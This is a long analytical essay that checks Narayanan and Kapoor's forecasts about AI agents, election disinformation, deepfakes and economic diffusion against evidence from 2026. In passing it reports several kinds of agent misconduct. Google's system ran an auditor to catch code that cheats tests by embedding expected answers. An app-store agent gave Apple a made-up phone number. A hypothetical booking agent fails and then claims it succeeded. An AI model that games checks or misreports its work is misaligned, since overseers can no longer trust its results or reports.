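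Rabanser and colleagues also answered the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agreed that a perfectly accurate model would be reliable, but said that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. This reply is sound for a model that is right 60% or 80% of the time, but weaker for one that is almost always right. Under the consistency formula, an agent with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96 for consistency, no matter how its failures are spread. So the claim that reliability lags behind capability held through mid-2026 on these two benchmarks, but it could stop being true fairly suddenly as accuracy approaches 100%.

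### An operating system for $916

Benchmarks work best for short tasks that software can grade. Google offered a very different kind of evidence on 19 May 2026, when it said its agents had built an operating system good enough to play the game Doom (Google, 2026). The job took 93 agents and 15,314 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and would have cost a customer $916.92.

The agents had separate roles. An orchestrator divided up the work, and other agents wrote code, reviewed it or tried to break it. An auditor checked for cheating, such as code that passes a test by containing the expected answer. Another part of the system looked for agents that had stopped making progress, shut them down and started replacements. When the orchestrator was running out of memory, it wrote down the state of the project and handed over to a new orchestrator.

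Three days later, in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues criticized Google for not releasing the prompt, code and logs. They also objected that the single prompt ran to thousands of lines, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the instructions. Google said the final run needed no guidance or corrections from a person, but didn't say what that meant or how many attempts had failed. Google also said its agents might have reproduced one of the many simple operating systems online, but didn't report checking whether they had.

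The worry about copying was plausible. In an earlier run, the agents had finished suspiciously fast because they were reading records of previous attempts that the team had forgotten to delete. Google had disclosed this itself, and it also admitted that the system lacked many features of a modern operating system and that the code wasn't as good as an experienced developer's.

The critics gave Google credit for publishing the cost and said it was unrealistic to expect scientific rigor from what was effectively a press release. They also said the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods "without getting stuck or confused". A reader objected that they had just explained why Google's account couldn't support any such conclusion. The objection has some force, since Google built a way to replace stuck agents, probably because some did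 get stuck. If Google's account is accurate, the team of agents succeeded because it could recover when that happened.

That concession also means that an earlier forecast failed as worded. In November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* said that until AI could do virtually everything that top humans can, "it won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". Six months later, Narayanan and Kapoor described agents that could do so on certain kinds of tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who expect much faster progress, had also signed the forecast.

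### What one success can show

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't want people to dismiss experiments like Google's, which they call open-world evaluations. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do them properly. Researchers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and study its actions in detail instead of relying on an automatic score. They may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. They should report every intervention, along with the cost, and publish the logs.

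Kapoor and his colleagues tried this by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Writing the code was easier than the other steps, which included publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through the company's review. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

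The researchers warned Apple four weeks before making their findings public, because a cheap agent that can publish one app can publish thousands. The main use of such a test is to show what agents can do under good conditions before it becomes common. A benchmark with a limited budget for each task may miss this.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. Open-world evaluations therefore measure capability well but reliability poorly. They can also make the result look better than it is. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had hundreds of agents write a web browser with a million lines of code, and one of its engineers told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn’t download it and delete Chrome today".

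### Rewriting software that people use

Two later projects are better evidence because they replaced software that people already depended on. One was a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described translating about 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

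GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer, with a team in support, did most of the work in about three and a half months and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer also estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, but that is a guess, since nobody did the work both ways.

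Bun's rewrite averaged more than 48,000 lines a day. No engineer can read that much code carefully, so automatic tests must have done most of the checking. This works unusually well for a rewrite because the old program shows what the new one should do. An agent can run both on the same input and compare the results, and a mistake does no harm if the agent fixes it before release. In the 20-step example, this would mean that the agent notices most of its errors and can redo almost any step.

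This partly supports both sides of the 2025 dialogue. Cotra was right that error correction could make agents dependable enough for long projects without years of learning on the job, at least in programming. Narayanan had told her that agents work best where errors have minor consequences, as they do in a rewrite. Rabanser and colleagues similarly explain that coding assistants spread despite being unreliable because a person reviews their work before it takes effect.

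The critics were worse at predicting how soon agents would succeed than at explaining where they do. Nothing they wrote in 2024 would have led a reader to expect that, within about two years, one engineer and an AI could replace half a million lines of working software in less than two weeks.

### Did a personal assistant arrive by the end of 2026?

Cotra asked Narayanan what would change his mind, and offered the example of a fairly general-purpose assistant in 2025 or 2026 that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan said this would be a big shift. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, everyone thought such agents were a week away because they thought capability was the only obstacle. If developers overcame all the barriers within a year or two, "even for one application", he said it would "significantly change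 my evaluation".

The closest test of such an assistant is *iOSWorld*, a benchmark from June 2026. It simulates an iPhone with 26 apps that hold one fictional person's messages, payments and travel records, and sets 133 tasks. The best system completed 52% of the tasks, but only 37% of those that involved several apps, as planning a trip around someone's calendar does. Chakra's *Introducing MAGI Benchmark* reports that leading models complete fewer than 30% of its workplace tasks on the first try. Those tasks involve more than four applications each on average. Chakra built the benchmark itself, so this result deserves less weight.

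Part of the difficulty is that these agents often work by looking at a screen and clicking. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents remained brittle at this. The agents could only manage tasks a tenth to a hundredth as long as those they could do with text alone.

These results are far below what Cotra described, because an assistant that fails almost half its tasks doesn't work out of the box. The test isn't due until the end of 2026, a few weeks from now, but its condition doesn't appear to have been met. That conclusion deserves moderate confidence, because much stronger models came out after June and low scores can quickly become high ones, as happened on CORE-Bench.

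The words "even for one application" make his answer more demanding than it first appears. Narayanan was probably thinking of something like travel booking, but read literally, the condition could also cover programming, where agents have overcome most of the barriers well enough for engineers to hand them enormous jobs. A supporter would reply that an engineer supervised the Bun rewrite, while a personal assistant is supposed to work without anyone watching it. That is a fair reading of the conversation, but it also means that the most impressive agents of 2026 aren't evidence against him.

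### Will an agent be able to book a flight in 2029?

The Asterisk essay set a later date and a simpler task. Its authors wrote that none of them would be that surprised if, by the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. A footnote explains "reliably" by comparison with a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but won't book a flight to London by accident. An AI might get distracted by something on the page, fail to book anything and then claim that it had.

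It is too early to judge this prediction, and the result may not tell us much. "None of us would be that surprised" is loose enough that even a perfect booking agent in 2027 wouldn't strictly contradict it. Another footnote contains a sharper disagreement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would likely take much longer. If AI agents match human travel agents by 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong.

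Even then, someone will have to show that the agents have reached it. Suppose the standard is fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 bookings. An agent that fails exactly that often has a 5% chance of completing about 3,000 bookings without a mistake:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So it would take about 3,000 flawless bookings to be reasonably sure that an agent meets the standard. A perfect score on a test as small as *iOSWorld* would be far too little evidence, because an agent that fails one task in 50 would still complete all 133 tasks about 7% of the time. A company whose customers book flights through its agent could collect enough cases very quickly, but outside researchers would have to buy the tickets themselves.

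## Were they right that AI would not flood politics with disinformation?

Many people expected disinformation to be one of the first large harms of generative AI because propagandists don't need a reliable system. If one fake news story in five comes out badly, they can still use the other four. In his December 2022 Scientific American article *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, Gary Marcus wrote that LLMs were "almost certain to flood society with a tidal wave of misinformation".

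In their first AI Snake Oil post on ChatGPT, Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected claims that "the web will soon drown in an ocean of misinformation". They gave no reason until three months later, after a leak at Meta.

### The LLaMA leak

In early 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, an LLM it meant to share only with researchers who applied for access, but the model leaked about a week later. Anyone with the right skills could now run a capable model that no company could monitor or switch off, and many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation.

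In AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that models slightly weaker than LLaMA had been freely available for years. They knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They doubted that such use had gone unreported, because plenty of other misuse had been reported, such as students cheating on homework and bot-written submissions overwhelming a science fiction magazine. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies isn't what limits influence operations.

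They admitted that they could be wrong. As a test, they said people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still absent after a few more months. The test was rather one-sided, because they didn't say how many reports would show that the worries were justified. They thought the biggest threat from LLMs was probably a personalized conversation with each target, which researchers have since tested in persuasion experiments.

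### Why cheaper lies might not matter

Kapoor and Narayanan gave the fullest version of their argument that June, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but a propagandist still has to get people to see it and believe it. Suppose a propagandist pays a video editor $300 and spends another $9,700 on the accounts, advertisements and helpers that spread the video. If AI makes the video for free, the campaign costs 3% less.

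Their example was an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market in 2023. It was a poor fake, with fence bars that blurred into one another, and the local fire department soon debunked it. It spread because it came from a Twitter account with a blue check mark, which had become cheap and easy to get, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated it. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well.

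Persuasion is also difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan cited studies that found no meaningful effect of Russian social media accounts on attitudes or votes in the 2016 American election. But they acknowledged that AI might improve propagandists' "cultural fluency" when writing for people in other countries.

### The 78 deepfakes

In December 2024, after a year of elections around the world, the two checked their argument against actual cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It covered every entry in the WIRED AI Elections Project, a database of known political uses of AI in that year's elections.

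For each case, they asked whether the person responsible meant to deceive anyone. A fake recording of a candidate counted as deceptive, but a parody, an openly AI-translated speech or a chatbot's mistake did not. Half the cases, 39, were not deceptive. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception in the whole database.

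They then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a Photoshop expert or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. The most notorious case was a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call played a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it.

Misleading media made without AI, often called cheap fakes, also outnumbered AI content, by seven to one in the News Literacy Project's records of the American election and by over 20 to one in Bangladesh. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan thought such crude edits worked because misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and aren't inclined to look closely.

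The study has serious limits. A database of known cases leaves out any fake good enough to escape notice. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that many entries might be missing, though a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had only 133. They counted cases, not viewers, so a robocall to thousands of voters counted the same as an image hardly anyone saw. They also priced items one at a time. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a single video, but a hundred articles at $300 each would cost $30,000.

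They thought their point about demand applied best to polarized countries with close races, where voters already have all the misinformation they want. The study's subtitle, "Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem", is much broader. Even so, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had taken the threat seriously, later wrote in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that the study matched his own analysis. In 2023, in *Political Disinformation and AI*, he had called generative AI "a tool uniquely suited to Internet-era propaganda", while admitting that nobody knew what its effects would be.

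### The 2026 midterms

AI content was no longer scarce by the 2026 American midterms. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which must have been about $60,000 at most. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the ads.

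Campaigns paid the $187 million to promote the ads, not to make them. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) reports that making them had become quick and inexpensive. This is the pattern Kapoor and Narayanan described, in which nearly all the money goes to reaching an audience.

Many of the ads weren't trying to pass as real. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, describes ads that show a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman and a candidate for governor as a gladiator. Others are harder to classify. Shuham describes an ad in which a lifelike Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, lingers at the end of a birthday party and stabs at a half-eaten cake. Few viewers would mistake it for news footage, but it shows a real man doing something he never did. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on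 almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, report that many ads didn't disclose their use of AI.

Javaid (2026) concludes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads didn't sway voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. His win is weak evidence by itself, since he might have won by more without the deepfakes, and Republicans lost races up and down the ballot for reasons that may have had nothing to do with advertising. Republican strategists also said campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

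Only 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to a Pew survey cited by Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August and found that they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of them couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

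The claim about elections has held. There is no good evidence from the 2024 cases or the midterms that AI deception moved many votes, and by 2026 AI content was no longer scarce enough to explain that lack of evidence.

### A Russian think tank and seven Iranian journalists

Organized influence campaigns are a harder test for the argument. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose accounts the company had banned. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few earlier ones had scored above 2. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

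The Russians worked mainly in Latin America, where they tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. They ran a supposed research center under an invented director, Mia Clark. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the center's local employees apparently had no idea who they were working for, and they produced much of its published research themselves, in good faith. During protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

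Most of these tactics would have been familiar to propagandists in 2016. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI also found that campaigns that placed stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those using fake social media accounts. The outlets already had an audience, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that reaching an audience is the expensive part of spreading disinformation.

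The Iranian campaign fits their argument less well. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used AI to pitch and polish long articles, nearly 100 of which appeared in about a dozen outlets. The articles drew few comments. But Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the writing felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. He said an operation like this would have struggled a lot more a few years earlier.

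This was the cultural fluency that Kapoor and Narayanan had allowed for in 2023, and it affects distribution too. An editor who accepts an article gives its author a free audience, and editors are more likely to accept well-written articles. Reducing the cost of producing a well-written article can therefore also reduce the cost of distributing it. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* had warned that AI might change how malicious content spreads as well as how people make it.

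OpenAI's ratings are limited evidence. Fact-checks and official denials show that a story spread, but not that it changed anyone's mind, and the Russians took credit for some events they hadn't caused. On the other hand, OpenAI can only see operators who use its products.

Kapoor and Narayanan's record on influence campaigns is mixed. No cases of AI use in these campaigns had been documented in March 2023, but some have been since, and in at least one, people used AI to do something they would have found hard without it. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan forecast that AI wouldn't make disinformation "radically more effective", and so far it hasn't.

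### Could the effect be real but hard to see?

The sociologist Matthew Salganik raised a good objection soon after the LLaMA post. Wildlife biologists adjust their counts because some species are easier to spot than others. Similarly, if propagandists hide better than cheating students do, a lack of reports is weak evidence that there are few of them. The reply was that software for detecting AI text makes many mistakes on individual texts but is much more accurate across many texts.

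A calculation shows what the reply gets right. Suppose a detector flags 25% of AI-written posts and 2% of human ones, and it flags 5% of all the posts on a site. If s is the share that AI wrote, then

0.25s + 0.02(1 − s) = 0.05

which gives s ≈ 0.13. So even a detector that misses three-quarters of AI text can produce a usable estimate. But the estimate depends on knowing the 25%, and someone who is trying to avoid detection will push that number down. If the detector really catches only 10% of the AI posts, the same 5% of flags means that AI wrote 38% of the site.

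*Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in Taiwan and India, disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. Creators often make their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations, and social context helps determine whether their work catches on. The study also reports harmful uses that don't depict anyone deceptively. In Taiwan, for example, people who work against propaganda worried about efforts to make certain opinions look more common than they are. Each post could pass for a sincere opinion, so none would appear in a database of deepfakes.

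AI can also do damage when nothing has been faked. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real. A politician caught on a genuine recording can then claim that AI made it, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this danger in 2024 but treated it as a separate problem, and counting deepfakes doesn't measure it. Election officials would probably disagree that it is separate, since they regard public trust as their most valuable asset, according to Bode and Groome.

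These are strong arguments against the claim that political misinformation isn't an AI problem. They give much weaker support to Marcus's prediction, because a tidal wave of misinformation should be easy to see. They also don't show how large the hidden effect is.

### Did the web drown?

The remark of December 2022 was about the whole web, which did fill up with AI text. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles and estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new ones. The share had risen quickly after ChatGPT came out, then leveled off during 2024. But Graphite also found that AI wrote only about 14% of the articles in Google's search results. These figures share the weakness of detectors described above, though most people who publish AI-written shopping guides have less reason than a propagandist to hide their use of AI.

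But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was about misinformation, and an AI-written shopping guide can be accurate. There is less evidence about falsehoods. In 2024 Government Technology reported on research using Community Notes, the program in which users of X add context to misleading posts. The research found no "overwhelming flood" of generated content, while real images and videos taken out of context remained a problem. The research covered only posts on X that volunteers chose to annotate.

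The results are mixed but lean towards the critics. Machine-written pages multiplied in only about two years, so anyone who expected that was right. It's still unclear whether those pages made the web much less truthful, and the search results suggest that people don't read most of them.

### Sexual images made without consent

In their June 2023 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan sorted malicious uses by how much worse AI made them and how good the existing defenses were. They were much more worried about non-consensual sexual images than about political disinformation. A false political story has to reach many people to have any effect, whereas a fake nude can do terrible harm even if only the victim's classmates see it. An extortionist may need to show it only to the victim.

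In the figures they cited, pornographic deepfakes already far outnumbered political ones. Pornography made up 96% of deepfakes online in 2019, and more than nine in ten victims were women. One Telegram group alone had over 100,000 deepfakes on public display by mid-2020. The 2024 database contained 35 attempts at political deception worldwide, although it counted cases rather than images, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

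Governments have since treated the problem as urgent. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Around New Year 2026, users of X got its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women, and sometimes children, in ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. That total includes images of people in swimwear and may include images of people who don't exist, so the number of victims was smaller. Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation in January 2026, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.

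Kapoor and Narayanan's claim held, because the documented damage from fake sexual images is far greater than from political disinformation. Comparing a harm to individuals with a harm to democracy is still partly a matter of values. They had dismissed many political deepfakes because anyone with Photoshop could have made them. Photoshop could also produce fake nudes, but few people had the skill or patience to make them that way, and Grok removed the need for both.

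## Has AI spread through the economy as slowly as they predicted?

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy, even if the models kept improving quickly. The phrase "AI is normal technology" is their description of today's AI as a tool people control, and their prediction that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and that its effects will arrive gradually. It is also their recommendation that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the internet, and not like a separate species.

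### From invention to diffusion

The economic argument distinguishes AI's capabilities from their use. In this argument, a new capability has to pass through four stages before it changes an economy. The table combines the essay's definitions with material from Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
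|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | LLMs | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Studies of professionals using the product | Making a capable system reliable |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning, and concerns about safety |
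| Diffusion | Organizations, laws and habits change around the technology | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganization, laws and norms |

The limit on invention looks like the weakest of the four. Capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before, although researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's LLMs, for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their prediction would stand even if progress in methods could speed up without bound.

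Innovation is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess and other games in only a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced data for improving the software again. But to keep the cars safe, developers could make each round only a little more ambitious than the last, so the process took over two decades.

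Their main example of slow diffusion is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory typically had one engine turning a long shaft, with belts running from the shaft to the machines. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned the building around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity statistics showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

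A hospital tool shows why AI is adopted more slowly in safety-critical work. The health software company Epic sold a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools for longer.

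Faster invention might not shorten the whole process much. Suppose, for illustration, that the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years. If AI made invention, the first stage, instantaneous, the total would fall from 30 years to 28. Real stages overlap, and users' experience feeds back into products, but most of the delay would still come from the later stages.

### What exactly did they predict?

Besides the general claim about decades, Narayanan and Kapoor made several more specific ones in 2025:

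- Slow diffusion would continue to be the norm in tasks where errors have serious consequences.
- Generative AI would eventually be involved in most knowledge work, much as the internet is. Narayanan's slides say the internet had small effects on productivity, destroyed a few professions and helped people in the vast majority of jobs.
- A growing share of human work would consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control.
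- The world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

The last one comes from their September 2025 guide to the essay. Kapoor had made the general claim before the essay came out. In a set of forecasts for 2025 published by the Mozilla Foundation, he wrote that putting AI to productive use would be slower and less striking than improving its capabilities, and "might take decades rather than years".

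### How much of the working day involves AI?

By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers who produced this estimate put the resulting gain in labor productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The two ranges fit a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of working hours × gain per hour

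0.875% = 3.5% × 25%

An hour of work with AI therefore produced about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that ChatGPT's users had only doubled, from 100 million to 200 million, in the year or so after its first two months. They took this as a sign that growth had slowed sharply once curious early users had tried it. But the slowdown didn't last, and OpenAI's count of weekly users rose about sixfold by December 2026.

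AI use has spread furthest among programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which over 70% of developers used AI every day. Some employers now require it. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

People and firms have taken up AI quickly, but the thesis is about how intensively they use it. The most relevant measure of adoption is therefore the share of working hours spent using AI. That share has surely risen well above its 2024 level, but counts of users can't show by how much.

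### A company that doubled its output of code

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software firm that tried to speed up diffusion with a mandate. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The firm officially measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

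The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, along with logs showing who used AI and when. They compared each developer with their own earlier record rather than with non-users, because early adopters were already far more productive than other developers. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

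| Measure | Earlier level | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Spending on Claude Code per developer per month | $42 (July 2025) | $856 |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. AI accounted for only part of the increase in output, because output also rose for reasons that affected everyone. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods underestimate a benefit that grows with experience. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when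 to start using AI.

The developers don't appear to have gamed the target. Their pull requests got larger, and a greater share added features or fixed bugs. The developers worked only about one extra day a month, and the share of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat. These figures don't measure how much the additional code was worth.

In 2022, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted whether generating code saves time, which was reasonable for the early tools. Controlled experiments found speedups of 21% to 56% on isolated tasks, but in a small 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. The doubt no longer holds for the coding agents of 2026, because developers now produce much more code without working much longer.

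AI's effect on old code supports the comparison with electricity. AI raised output by 44% in collections of code that the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The older code, some of which dates from 2012, may be hard to adapt, like a factory built around a steam engine. But the newer code also uses more modern programming technology, so age may not be the cause.

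The timing fits the thesis less well, since this company moved much of its code review onto AI within months, whereas reorganizing a factory around electricity took decades. He and his colleagues describe the company as an unusually favorable case, with no limits on how much AI its developers could use, and regard its gains as an upper bound. Even so, 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never used either of the coding tools recorded in the logs, though some may have left before the tools arrived.

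The study also tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that human work would move towards controlling AI. There was more work to check, and each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. But the median reviewer commented on no more pull requests than before, and approved about twice as many without comment. They had warned in their essay that a person who must approve every AI decision tends to become a rubber stamp. They were right about that risk, but the company gave much of the work of controlling AI to another AI.

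### More code, but not much more software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked how much of the gains in writing code reached users. They combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, with records of the developers' AI use, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not.

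Autocomplete tools, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%, respectively. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the 180% increase led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. The two accounts disagree on the figure for releases, but both show that most of the increase in coding did not carry through to released software.

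Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard economic formula shows how severe that is. Let A be the amount of coding that AI helps with, H the human effort on everything else, such as deciding what to build and checking it, and Y the finished software. If both inputs carry equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

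Y = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Start with A and H both equal to 1, so that Y is also 1, and keep the human effort fixed:

| Increase in coding | Increase in finished software |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21% |
| 180% | 24% |
| 900% | 26% |
| Unlimited | 26% |

This illustration assumes equal weights, which don't come from the study, but the output is close to what the researchers observed. Once the human part of the work becomes the bottleneck, even an infinite supply of code hardly helps.

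In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Total usage may understate AI's effect, because people have limited time for apps, and a better calendar app can replace a worse one without adding to the total. Even so, these findings are the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, and they come from software, where AI has advanced furthest.

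National statistics have shown little sign of a transformation either. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in 2026 that average GDP growth and unemployment below 5% were to be expected from a normal general-purpose technology. In a reply that May in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan welcomed his agreement on the economy but disputed his view of the risks.

### Have the job losses started?

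In the same reply, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that rapid and widespread job losses were unlikely, giving as an example the imminent "white-collar bloodbath" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of. The essay had already acknowledged substantial job losses in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation.

Layoffs attributed to AI have so far been modest. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count may be off in either direction, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway and others may not mention its role. Goldman thinks AI is hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer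 service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centers has added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend, though workers laid off from fields like graphic design are unlikely to get those jobs.

Hiring gives more cause for concern. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs, which would explain why layoff counts look so small.

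They call AI a possible cause, but the timing suggests it can't be the only one. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, and more than a year later, generative AI was still used for at most 3.5% of working hours. Unless employers stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, something else must have started the decline. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are plausible causes. AI could still have caused a growing part of the gap since then.

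Call centers are a cleaner test because chatbots compete directly with their workers. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its members had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, so some of the work may be moving instead of disappearing.

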